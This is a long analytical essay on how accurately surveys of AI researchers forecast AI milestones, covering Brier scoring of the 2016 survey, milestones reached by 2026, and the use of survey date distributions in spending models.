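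Larger surveys find smaller differences between sectors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences in belief between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and people in policy. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses 4,260 responses to a summer 2024 survey of people who had published AI papers, with 77% of the responses coming from people in universities or research organisations. Researchers in firms were more likely to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks and to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), but on many questions the sectors hardly differed. Neither survey reports separate results for staff of the leading companies, who are a small part of industry and may well be an exception.

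Counting them properly would not change ESPAI's date much, because they are few. If 5% of conference authors worked at those companies, none of them answered in 2023, and all of them were certain of HLMI by 2047, adding them would raise the average probability for that year from 50% to 52.5%. The main disagreement is over whether their opinions deserve extra weight, which a better sample would not settle.

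O'Donovan and colleagues object to ESPAI from the opposite direction, arguing that it treats researchers as having privileged access to the future and that asking them for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied their views are. Their own survey asked whether AGI is inevitable, without defining AGI, and 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The results give a fair picture of a divided field, but they contain no dates, so they can't show whether opinion is changing. Nonresponse is also a problem, since only 7.6% of the 99,516 invited authors began the questionnaire, about half the rate that ESPAI achieved in 2023 with a $50 reward.

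## The 2016 milestone forecasts scored in 2023

According to Grace and colleagues, the 2016 respondents gave 20 of the 32 narrow tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years, so a first check of their forecasts was possible by early 2023. Patrick Levermore of the think tank Rethink Priorities posted one on 1 March 2023, seven months before the third survey opened, and found that the forecasts had been about right on average.

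### Deciding whether a milestone has happened

Scoring a milestone forecast means settling what its wording requires, deciding whether the milestone has been met, working out the probability respondents gave of its being met by then, and comparing that probability with the outcome. The wording can be the hardest part. For example, one task was to outperform professional game testers on all Atari games "using no game-specific knowledge". The median respondent gave this a 10% chance by 2021 and a 50% chance by 2026. By April 2020, DeepMind had announced that its Agent57 program beat a human baseline on the 57 Atari games researchers normally use as a test.

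Grace (2020), in *Atari early*, checked the wording of the Atari milestone phrase by phrase. For at least 49 of the games, the baseline came from a professional tester, though one who had practised each game for only about two hours. There are hundreds of Atari games, but researchers had picked 50 of the 57 test games at random from a longer list, so a system that could play those could probably play the rest. She also thought that Agent57 used no game-specific knowledge, though she was not sure how specialists would read that phrase. She concluded that the task was more likely than not already feasible, about a year before the 10% date and six years before the 50% date. Three years later, Levermore marked the same task as not reached.

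The forecasts are harder to score because the survey counts a task as feasible if a top lab could do it within a year, even if no lab has tried. Levermore looked for public results instead. He took February 2023 as six and a half years after the survey, and treated anything labs had publicly done by then as feasible a year earlier, at five and a half years. This rule counts a task as a failure if a lab could have done it but never tried, so he accepts that his count is probably too low.

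### From three dates to one score

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) used the median answers of respondents who were asked for a number of years rather than a probability. The other respondents had given probabilities for 2026 and later, which could not be scored yet. For writing simple Python code, such as a sorting program, the medians were 3 years for a 10% chance, 10 years for 50% and 20 years for 90%. After five and a half years only the 10% date had passed, so the paper treated the forecast as 10%.

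The Brier score is the square of the gap between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Levermore judged that AI could write such code, so the score for this task is

(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

If AI had failed, the score would have been 0.01. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Across all 32 tasks his rule produces 24 forecasts of 10%, seven of 50% and one of 90%. Six of the 24 tasks happened, as did three of the seven and the one at 90%. The average is therefore

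(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01) / 32 = 6.80 / 32 ≈ 0.21

which is a little better than the 0.25 that a forecaster would earn by always saying 50%.

Levermore judged that ten milestones had happened and estimated that the respondents, based on their probabilities, had expected about nine. The table lists the ten, with forecast years from the medians that AI Impacts published and arrival years from *Through a Glass Darkly*, where the blogger Scott Alexander graded the same list.

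| Task that Levermore counted as reached | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | Year reached | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 | 0.01 |
| Sort images into classes never seen in training | 2018 | late 2020 | 2021 | 0.25 |
| Learn to sort very long lists of numbers | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 0.25 |
| Answer factual questions by searching the web | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 0.25 |
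| Write simple Python code | 2019 | 2026 | 2021 | 0.81 |
| Answer questions that have no settled answer | 2020 | 2026 | 2022 | 0.81 |
| Answer open-ended questions by searching the web | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 | 0.81 |
| Explain a machine's moves in a computer game | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 | 0.81 |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 2021 | 2026 | 2021 | 0.81 |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 2021 | 2026 | 2022 | 0.81 |

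He judged that the other 22 had not happened, and for most of them the 50% date was still ahead.

| 50% chance by | Task that Levermore counted as not reached |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Beat the best players at Angry Birds |
| 2021 | Beat the best StarCraft II players; beat novices at half of all Atari games after 20 minutes' training |
| Late 2021 | Fold laundry like a shop employee |
| 2022 | Handle telephone banking |
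| 2023 | Translate like a bilingual amateur; write a high-school history essay that earns high marks |
| 2024 | Recognise an object from one labelled picture; beat the best Go players with no more practice than they have had |
| 2026 | Translate speech learned from subtitled films; read aloud like a voice actor; play a random computer game after ten minutes; beat professional testers at all Atari games; win a 5 km race on two legs; assemble any LEGO set; write a top-forty song; imitate a Taylor Swift song; work out the physical laws of a virtual world |
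| 2036 and later | Translate a newly discovered language (2036); write a best-seller (2046); match the best Putnam entrants (2051); prove publishable theorems (2066) |

Angry Birds, a game in which players knock down structures with a catapult, is the clearest case of a milestone that came later than forecast. The median respondent gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best players by 2022. Organisers have held a yearly contest for programs since 2012, but Wolter, Haase and Kirsch (2023) reported in *AI Birds* that no program had come close to the average human player. Their own program had won the contest three times. Programs in the contest must work from screenshots without knowing the game's physics, and they can't play millions of practice rounds because the game runs in real time. One program that learned from about 115,000 game situations solved three of the eight levels in its 2017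 quarter-final.

The task may still have been feasible, because students built much of the winning program, whereas the survey asked about the best-resourced labs. When a commenter raised this point, Levermore guessed a 40–50% chance that top labs would have managed two of four missed tasks (Angry Birds, laundry, Atari after 20 minutes, and Go with human amounts of practice) if they had started a year earlier. The cut-off date also reduced the penalty. At five and a half years the Angry Birds forecast counts as 50% and scores 0.25, but six months later it would have counted as 90% and scored 0.81.

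### Two published scores

The copy of the post on AI Impacts' blog still gives a score of 0.19. Alexander had challenged several judgements in the comments, and on 3 March Levermore changed two of them. He changed StarCraft from reached to not reached because DeepMind's program had not reliably beaten the best player on equal terms. He changed the milestone for explaining a machine's moves from not reached to reached after ChatGPT explained its moves to him in a game of Scrabble.

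The number of milestones reached stayed at ten. The StarCraft change had no effect on the score because that forecast was 50%. The whole difference between 0.19 and 0.21 comes from the game-explaining task, whose score rose from 0.01 to 0.81, which moves the average by 0.025.

### Later, sooner or shuffled

In the revised version, Levermore also tested whether the respondents would have scored better if they had expected faster or slower progress overall. He found that the score would have been 0.26 (0.27 in his detailed list) if every forecast had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if every forecast had been 1.5 times nearer. Both are worse than the respondents' 0.21, so he concluded that they had been neither too cautious nor too bold.

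The margin may be smaller than that. Applying the rule he describes to his published medians reproduces 0.21 for the actual forecasts but gives about 0.24 for the later set and 0.25 for the nearer set. The order is the same, but changing a couple of judgements could reverse it.

He worried that rounding down to 10%, 50% or 90% was unfair to the respondents, since a task given a 50% chance by 2022 counts as only 10% likely by late 2021. The rounding matters little, because using linear interpolation between each task's three dates to estimate its probability at five and a half years gives an expected total of 9.2 milestones and a score of 0.22.

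It is less clear that the respondents knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that they did. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all shuffles is about 0.27. A forecaster who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine in 32) would have scored 0.22. So the respondents were good at predicting how many tasks AI would manage, but much worse at predicting which ones.

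### The disputed judgements

Levermore made the judgements himself and says he wrote the post quickly, without his organisation's usual checks. His 90% interval for the number of milestones reached runs from 7 to 15. Alexander's list is almost identical, but the two had discussed the cases and each had changed his mind about some, so it isn't an independent check.

Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts objected to the two sorting tasks. The Python question describes a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, whereas a model trained on public code has already seen many sorting programs. Levermore replied that "given" refers to what the system receives when someone uses it, not to its training. Stein-Perlman later deferred to him on the task of sorting long lists, where Levermore's evidence did not come from a language model.

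After a few tests, Alexander thought ChatGPT already translated as well as a bilingual amateur. Levermore asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they translated web pages better than AI did.

The history essay caused the longest argument. In the discussion under the LessWrong copy of *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, one reader had ChatGPT write about whaling and the industrial revolution, the survey's own example, and a history teacher graded the essay 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. Levermore soon accepted that newer systems, Microsoft's Bing chat and then GPT-4, met the standard, but he left the task as not reached because they came out after his cut-off. Alexander lists it as reached in 2023, the year by which respondents had given it a 50% chance.

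Each dispute can be run through the same formula.

| Judgements | Milestones reached | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Both sorting tasks not reached | 8 | 0.19 |
| As Levermore published them | 10 | 0.21 |
| History essay also reached | 11 | 0.24 |
| Essay and all Atari games also reached | 12 | 0.26 |
| Essay, Atari and translation also reached | 13 | 0.29 |

A judge who counted milestones as met more readily would therefore have found the respondents' forecasts too late, and less accurate than always answering 50%. Levermore counted only public achievements, which makes his method more likely to find their timing about right or too early.

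The 32 outcomes are also a small sample. Even if they were independent, chance would typically move the total by about two in either direction. They are far from independent, because one system can achieve several tasks at once. Alexander counts five that ChatGPT was the first to achieve. Each forecast also relies on few people. Only 24 to 52 respondents considered each task in 2016, and Levermore used the answers of roughly half of them. Grace noted that just 19 people had answered the question behind the 10% date for Atari.

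### Whether the success was luck

Alexander was impressed by the 2016 answers until he looked at those from 2022. Respondents to the second survey gave AI a 50% chance of winning at poker by 2027, although he and the other judges agreed that it had reached that level in 2019. They expected AI to write simple Python code by 2025, but he dates that to 2021. Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about things that had already happened. To rule this out, he looked at five tasks that ChatGPT achieved within four months of the survey's close, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years.

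He suspects that people give a number that sounds right for a problem of a certain difficulty, whatever year it is. Someone who says "about six years" for any moderately hard task will be right in 2016 if AI takes six years, but far off in 2022 if it takes four months. The answers partly fit this. The forecast date for the median task moved three years later between the two surveys. All the dates would have moved six years later if respondents had repeated the same waiting times, and none would have moved if they had kept their original dates.

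This is a serious objection to inferring much forecasting skill from the 2016 result, but the evidence for it depends on the same contested judgements. For instance, if a stricter judge denied that ChatGPT could explain any machine's play in any game, the 2022 respondents' nine-year forecast for that task would no longer look absurd.

### From narrow tasks to human-level AI

Levermore warned that accuracy over five years may be a poor guide to accuracy over forty. The best test so far comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament with 169 experts and superforecasters. After 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-run dangers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the correlations were all close to zero. Accurate short-range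 forecasters did not favour any particular view of the long run, so their record can't be used to choose between such views. It is not yet known whether they will also be more accurate about the long run.

The scoring is evidence against the view that AI researchers always expect progress to be too slow. By early 2023, their forecasts had been too late for language and code and too early for games and robots, and the errors roughly cancelled out. Nothing in that record suggested that their date for HLMI should be earlier. Levermore even advised readers to move slightly away from any estimate more than 1.5 times nearer or further than the experts' own. The 2022 survey put HLMI 38 years away, so the nearer threshold was about 25 years. The researchers surveyed in October 2023 put it 24 years away, slightly nearer than that threshold.

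## Milestones reached since 2023

Levermore could score the 2016 forecasts only up to early 2023, when the tasks that researchers considered hardest were still far off. AI has since done at least one of them. Researchers surveyed in October 2023 estimated a 50% chance that AI would solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics by 2050. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI solved one in September 2026, 24 years before that date. But even good forecasts of dozens of events will include a few that happen long before the expected year. A fair test would count how many milestones came early and work out how unlikely that number was under the forecasts.

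### Forecasts that can be tested

Many of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey are poor tests because machines could already do them. The seven tasks added that year and the two older mathematics tasks, the Putnam competition and publishable theorems, are better tests.

The surveyed researchers gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of being achieved by AI within ten years. The last of these in Grace and colleagues' ordering is finding and patching a security flaw in widely used open-source software without human help. Researchers expected machines to fold laundry, assemble LEGO, match the best Putnam entrants and outrun the fastest humans over five kilometres before then.

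Respondents expected the other six tasks to take more than ten years. They gave AI an even chance of replicating a machine learning study within 12 years, and of working out the equations that govern a virtual world in the same time. Their even-chance forecasts were 17 years for wiring a house, 19 for researching and writing a machine learning paper, 22 for proving publishable theorems and 27 for solving the open problem.

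The survey papers show the 25% and 75% years only as bars on a chart, but they can be estimated. If a task has the same chance of becoming feasible in every year, the formula from the two-person example, 1 − 2^(−t/m), reaches 25% after 0.415 × m years and 75% after 2 × m years, where m is the number of years until the forecast reaches 50%. Forecasts with more published points can be used to check the formula. For HLMI, where m is 24, it gives 3.6 years for the 10% point and 7.7 for the 20% point, compared with 4 and 8 in the survey. For FAOL it gives 14 and 30 years, compared with 14 and 28. Above 50% the formula is inaccurate. It gives 56 years for HLMI's 80% point, but the survey's average curve reaches 80% only after 87.

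The estimated 25% years below should therefore be about right, while the 75% years are probably too early. The curves for narrow tasks could differ in shape from the HLMI curve, though. For example, the 2016 medians for writing simple Python code reached 10% after three years, while the formula with the same 50% date reaches 10% after a year and a half. If the averaged curves for other tasks also start slowly, the true 25% years are later than these estimates, and respondents expected early arrivals even less.

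| Task | 25% year (estimated) | 50% year | 75% year (estimated) | Implied chance by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open-source language model | by 2025 | by 2028 | about 2033 | at least 34% |
| Build a website that takes payments | by 2025 | by 2028 | about 2033 | at least 34% |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | by 2027 | by 2033 | about 2043 | at least 19% |
| Find and patch a security flaw | by 2027 | by 2033 | about 2043 | at least 19% |
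| Replicate a machine learning study | 2028 | 2035 | 2047 | 16% |
| Wire a new house | 2030 | 2040 | 2057 | 12% |
| Research and write a machine learning paper | 2031 | 2042 | 2061 | 10% |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 2032 | 2045 | 2067 | 9% |
| Solve a long-standing open problem | 2034 | 2050 | 2077 | 7% |

For the first four tasks, the papers give only a limit on the 50% year, so the table uses that limit.

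### Mathematics

In the survey's open-problem task, the system receives a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, and must solve one "without more input from humans". In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, AI solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

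The milestone doesn't depend on how much help people gave the model on that problem, because OpenAI published many more results a few weeks later. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had worked from a list of about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. These conditions closely match the survey question. People chose the list, but the question allows that, and some of the several hundred results must have come from one prompt with no further guidance. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, but this doesn't affect whether the milestone was met.

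The milestone therefore fell in September or early October 2026, about eight years before its estimated 25% year.

Even at the end of 2024, researchers did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem of the Millennium kind soon. AI Impacts has now published the fourth survey in its series, conducted that December, and its results page, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But according to Todd, the median forecast for this milestone was about 2054, four years later than in the 2023 survey. The difference could easily be noise, since the comparison of the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for publishable theorems had a margin of seven years either way. Still, a 50% chance in 30 years implies only about a 4% chance within the 21 months that it actually took.

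The theorem-proving milestone is more open to dispute. It requires a system that "routinely and autonomously" proves theorems fit for top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". OpenAI's October work produced hundreds of results in one batch, which counts as routine, and used one prompt per problem, which is close to autonomous. It does not clearly show a model choosing its own theorems, because most of the statements came from the list.

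One reply is that a model making partial progress on a problem has to decide which partial result to state and prove, so it generates some theorems itself. Another is that the survey question is only whether a leading lab could build such a system in under a year. If a lab's model can already prove the theorems it is given, which looks like the harder half, getting it to find theorems worth proving within a year seems a modest step. Someone who thinks choosing good questions is the hard part of mathematics would disagree and count the milestone as unmet. The question refers to journals "today", so the milestone would not change if editors raised their standards because AI had made theorems easier to produce.

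The Putnam competition is an easier milestone because its problems all have known solutions and the survey's description sets no limit on time or computing cost. The best indirect measure is FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems whose answers a computer can check. AI's best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to about 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% in September 2026. FrontierMath grades only final answers, while the Putnam requires written proofs, but a model that writes proofs of open problems can write those too. Matching the best entrants was almost certainly feasible by September 2026, and probably well before. Among respondents to the 2016 survey who were asked for a number of years, the median forecast was 2051.

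The 2023 respondents seem to have been most wrong about how long AI would take to get from contest mathematics to research. They expected at least twelve years between AI succeeding at the Putnam and proving publishable theorems, and five more before it solved an open problem. Todd also expected a larger gap than there was between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights, and he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving an open problem by December 2027. AI came close to solving all of FrontierMath in the same month that it solved Navier–Stokes.

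### Code, security and machine learning research

No event outside mathematics shows as clearly that a milestone has been reached, but benchmark results are relevant to several of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes many of these results in its review of forecasts made for the end of 2025.

To meet the fine-tuning milestone, a system must download an open-source language model and train it further to improve its score on a predetermined benchmark. RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine learning problems, includes fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model. A system scores 0 if it does no better than the starting code and 1 if it matches human experts. By the end of 2025 the top score was 1.13, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The milestone requires only some improvement, while RE-Bench scores rise with the size of the improvement, so a system that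 beats experts on average should easily meet the milestone. However, RE-Bench supplies starting code, whereas the milestone allows a one-sentence description, and Gemini's score covers only five of the seven problems. Even with these differences, it is reasonable to count the milestone as met. Its 25% year was 2025 at the latest, so it was met near the early end of the interval or inside it.

Researchers ranked finding and patching a security flaw in a project with more than 100,000 users, from a single-sentence prompt, last among the 33 nearer tasks. This milestone was probably within reach about two years after the survey. Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, tests whether a system can find and exploit weaknesses, and the best score rose from 35% to 82% during 2025. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a system can fix real problems that users reported in Python projects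 on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Neither benchmark tests both skills together under the milestone's conditions, but a lab could very likely combine them within a year, which is enough to meet the definition of "feasible".

The payment website is ordinary commercial programming, and the closest evidence is a measure by METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimates the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that a model completes with 80% success. According to Todd, this length reached three hours in April 2026. A secure site with a front end, a back end and payments could well take a good developer longer than that. But the survey task doesn't require 80% success, and models can complete longer tasks at lower success rates. This milestone, too, has probably been met within its interval.

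The two research tasks are harder to judge. To replicate a study, a system must meet the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which people re-run published machine learning work. To write a paper, it must start from one sentence describing a research question and produce something that "could be accepted" at a leading conference. Taken literally, that phrase might include a system that produces a hundred weak papers, because reviewers disagree so much that one might get in. Most respondents presumably had in mind a system whose papers are usually good enough. The survey doesn't specify which reading applies, and nobody can judge whether the milestone has been reached without choosing one.

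RE-Bench doesn't settle it either. Epoch AI points out that its tasks are clean, with quick feedback and little to do in parallel, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A high score shows that a system can improve a given metric, but writing a paper also requires choosing a metric that answers the question and persuading other researchers that it does. The 25% year is 2031 for writing and 2028 for replication, so either task would be early if a judge counted it as met today.

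Wiring a house serves as a check on the other milestones because it requires physical work, and none of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's review involves a robot. The forecast gave the task only a 12% chance of being feasible by October 2026, so respondents did not expect any lab to be able to build a system that could do it by then.

| Task | Evidence that it is feasible | Latest date | Against the 2023 interval |
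|---|---|---|---|
| Open problem in mathematics | Direct | September or October 2026 | Before the 25% year |
| Publishable theorems | Direct, except for choosing the theorems | October 2026 | Before the 25% year, if met |
| Putnam competition | Inferred from harder mathematics | September 2026 | Before the 25% year or early in the interval |
| Fine-tuning | RE-Bench | End of 2025 | Early in the interval |
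| Security flaw | Cybench and SWE-bench, one half each | End of 2025 | Around the 25% year |
| Payment website | METR's time horizon | Spring 2026 | Inside the interval |
| Replicating and writing a paper | Disputed | None | Early, if met |
| Wiring a house | None | None | Not yet due |

None of these milestones can be late yet, because the earliest of their 75% years is around 2033. The most recent late milestone is Angry Birds, from the 2016 survey. It was late even if it has been reached since 2023, unless a well-funded lab could have reached it in time but never tried.

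The other tasks in the table may also have been feasible before any lab did them, so each event date is the latest possible date for feasibility. With Levermore's allowance of one year, the open-problem milestone was met around September 2025, less than two years after the 2023 survey and nine months after the 2024 respondents estimated it was three decades away.

### How many early arrivals to expect

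If forecasts are well calibrated, a quarter of events happen before the year by which forecasters gave them a 25% chance. In that case, AI should eventually achieve about ten of the 39 tasks that early, so one early achievement is little evidence of miscalibration. Only a count of early achievements can show whether the forecasts are miscalibrated, and three years is too short to complete that count. But it is possible to ask how many of the hardest tasks AI should have achieved by now.

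The six tasks with 50% dates more than ten years away are the cleanest set because their exact horizons are known. The formula gives each a 7% to 16% chance of being feasible by October 2026, for an expected total of 0.7 tasks. If the tasks were independent, the chances would be as follows.

| Number of the six hardest tasks feasible by October 2026 | Chance if the 2023 forecasts were right |
|---|---|
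| At least one | 53% |
| At least two | 15% |
| At least three | 2% |

So it was slightly more likely than not that AI would achieve at least one of these apparently remote tasks within three years. AI's solution of an open problem alone is no evidence that the respondents were miscalibrated. If the theorem-proving milestone has also been reached, the result is a moderate surprise. If a judge also accepts that AI can replicate machine learning studies or write conference papers, three milestones have been reached and the forecasts look clearly too late. The verdict on the whole 2023 survey therefore depends on judgements about wording, much as Levermore's did.

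Treating the two mathematics milestones as independent overstates how surprising it was that both were reached early. The forecasts gave a 9% chance of AI producing publishable theorems within three years and a 7% chance of it solving an open problem. If the tasks were independent, the chance of both would be about 0.7%. But one model did both in the same batch of work, and a system that could do one could probably do the other. If the two always came together, the chance of both would be 7%. The true figure is closer to 7%, so the two milestones should count as little more than one surprise.

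Dating the events earlier has the opposite effect. If Levermore's one-year allowance is right, the forecasts can be tested over only two years, and the chance that at least one of the six tasks would be achieved in that time drops from 53% to 39%.

Another way to weigh a single event is to compare its probability under the survey's forecast and under a faster view, in which every task takes a third as long as the respondents' 50% dates imply. An open problem has a 7% chance of being solved within three years on the survey's forecast and a 21% chance on the faster view. Someone who began with even odds between the two should therefore favour the faster view by nearly three to one after such a problem is solved, which is a real shift but far from proof. Events that don't happen also count as evidence. The chance that no lab could build a house-wiring robot by October 2026 is 88% on the survey's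 forecast and 69% on the faster view, so if none could, the odds fall back to a little over two to one.

The main weakness of this calculation is that it assumes AI progresses at a single speed. The evidence since 2023 fits better with AI moving much faster than expected in mathematics, somewhat faster in security work, and roughly on schedule in ordinary programming. Levermore's list had been similarly uneven.

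The ten-year mark for the 2016 survey passed in the middle of 2026. Levermore had to leave out the probabilities that respondents gave for that date, but anyone who judges the 32 tasks again can now score them without fitting a curve. This would be a better test than any in this section.

### Other forecasts from the same years

One- or two-year forecasts of benchmark results and revenue are much easier to score than forecasts of feasibility. Epoch AI reviewed predictions from 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. The respondents predicted where several measures would stand at the end of 2025.

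| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

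These forecasts were mostly good, with errors in both directions. The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model had already scored 24% when many people answered. The large errors were on hacking and revenue. Several respondents thought that labs would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking benchmark. Many assumed that revenue would keep doubling or tripling each year, but it grew almost fivefold from its true level at the end of 2024.

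The forecasters did less well on the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median forecast was a 60% chance of a rise in the cybersecurity rating, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. The Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time, though three related outcomes are a tiny sample.

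AI Digest found most of these forecasters through X and its newsletter, whereas ESPAI surveyed conference authors. Of the 73% with some experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. When asked about HLMI in ESPAI's words, half expected it by 2030, compared with 2047 for ESPAI's 2023 respondents. So people who expected human-level machines very soon made decent short-range forecasts and, if anything, underestimated some of the progress that followed.

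The panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute did worse. Todd joined it in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI had passed that score by the end of 2025. He had not expected it to reach 97% until 2030. He also forecast a score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, which was again well above average. AI reached 53% a year before that date.

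When the panel's spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the best model on METR's time-horizon measure could do tasks of 1.5 hours with 80% success. Asked for the best figure by the end of the year, the median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, while the survey was still open. By Todd's account, models had already reached three hours in April, which was most of the progress the panel had forecast for the next eight months. Superforecasters guessed that models would reach an eight-hour horizon in 2028, experts in 2030 and the public in 2037.

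From 18 months of such comparisons, Todd concludes that almost everyone expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI researchers did so to a lesser degree. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, though not by much. He estimates that what they promised in six months took between six and eighteen. He also finds that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers considered extreme.

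He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he forecast progress midway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. A rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because both are doublings, and a forecaster who thinks in percentage points will expect the next step to be small.

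Todd's review is persuasive about benchmarks in mathematics and code, but it's a weaker guide to progress in general because he chose which forecasts to examine and several of them track the same underlying improvement. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he says there have been none. His guess of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Of his five formal forecasts, three fell within the ranges he gave and the other two were much too slow.

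People with early dates for HLMI are not necessarily more reliable forecasters, even though those who expected slower progress have repeatedly been wrong. In Epoch AI's own group of forecasters, those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later, but were slightly less accurate, by a margin that could be chance. The 2022 forecasting tournament also found no connection between short-range accuracy and beliefs about the long run.

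## Survey distributions as inputs to models

Some people want to use these forecasts in calculations. A foundation deciding how fast to spend its money, for example, needs a probability for every possible arrival date, and the surveys supply these probabilities. Economists also cite the surveys. Of the six papers that Adamczewski found quoting only the HLMI date, two are about the economics of existential risk from AI, and one of those deals with interest rates.

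### From a date to a decision

A Monte Carlo model handles an uncertain date by drawing one at random from the distribution, calculating what would happen if AI arrived then, and repeating this, usually thousands of times. The average of the results is the expected outcome.

The simplest distribution is the constant yearly rate used earlier for the milestones. If the median horizon is m years, the computer turns a random number u between 0 and 1 into a waiting time with

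t = m · log₂(1 / (1 − u))

For the 2023 survey, the median m is 24 years. A draw of 0.10 gives about 4 years, or 2027, while 0.50 gives 2047 and 0.85 gives 2089. About 29% of draws fall in 2035 or earlier, because 1 − 2^(−12/24) = 0.293. The survey's published curve, which reaches 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, gives nearly the same probability for 2035.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government can spend $10 billion today on preparations that prevent a $40 billion loss if HLMI arrives by 2035 and are useless if it arrives later. Without preparations, the loss in each run is either $40 billion or zero.

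| Input | Median horizon | Chance of arrival by 2035 | Expected loss without preparations |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 2022 survey | 38 years | 21% | $8.4 billion |
| HLMI, 2023 survey | 24 years | 29% | $11.7 billion |
| HLMI, 2023, people who typed years | 17 years | 39% | $15.5 billion |
| HLMI, 2023, people who typed probabilities | 34 years | 22% | $8.7 billion |
| FAOL, 2023 | 93 years | 9% | $3.4 billion |

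Preparing is worth the money if the chance is above 25%, which is the case for two of the five inputs. The government's situation is the same in every row. The largest expected loss is more than four times the smallest, and both come from the same survey.

The result also depends on the date of the calculation. In December 2026, about 8% of the draws from the 2023 distribution fall in years that have passed without HLMI. A careful modeller discards these draws, which lowers the chance of arrival by 2035 from 29% to 23% and the expected loss to $9.2 billion. The preparations then no longer pay for themselves.

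### Three published models

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a survey date directly as an input. In its model, imaginary donors decide once a decade how to split their capital between safety research and investment. Everyone dies if they have not funded enough research when AGI arrives; otherwise, they enjoy whatever money is left. The arrival date follows a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which leaves a fair chance that AGI takes several times longer than the median. The model weighs all the possible dates at once instead of drawing them at random, but it uses the survey date in the same way.

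For the median, the post used AI Impacts' review of older surveys, which put a 50% chance of AGI at around 2050. The best plan was then to spend up to about 3% of the capital a year. If the median was ten years away, the best plan was to spend 5% a year for the first decade, and if it was 100 years away, to spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. In the 2023 survey, the median was 24 years away for HLMI, close to the 2050 case, and 93 years away for FAOL, close to the 100-year case. A donor who used the FAOL median would conclude that safety research could wait until the 2070s. The post presents this as a toy model, which assumes, among other simplifications, that money turns into research instantly.

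Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model of the same choice. Their funder divides money between research and influence over AI developers, both with diminishing returns, and tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. They ran it with median dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 and three levels of difficulty. The table gives the best average spending in the years to 2030, as an approximate share of the funder's capital per year. (Their text gives slightly different figures in different places.)

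| Difficulty of making AGI go well | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
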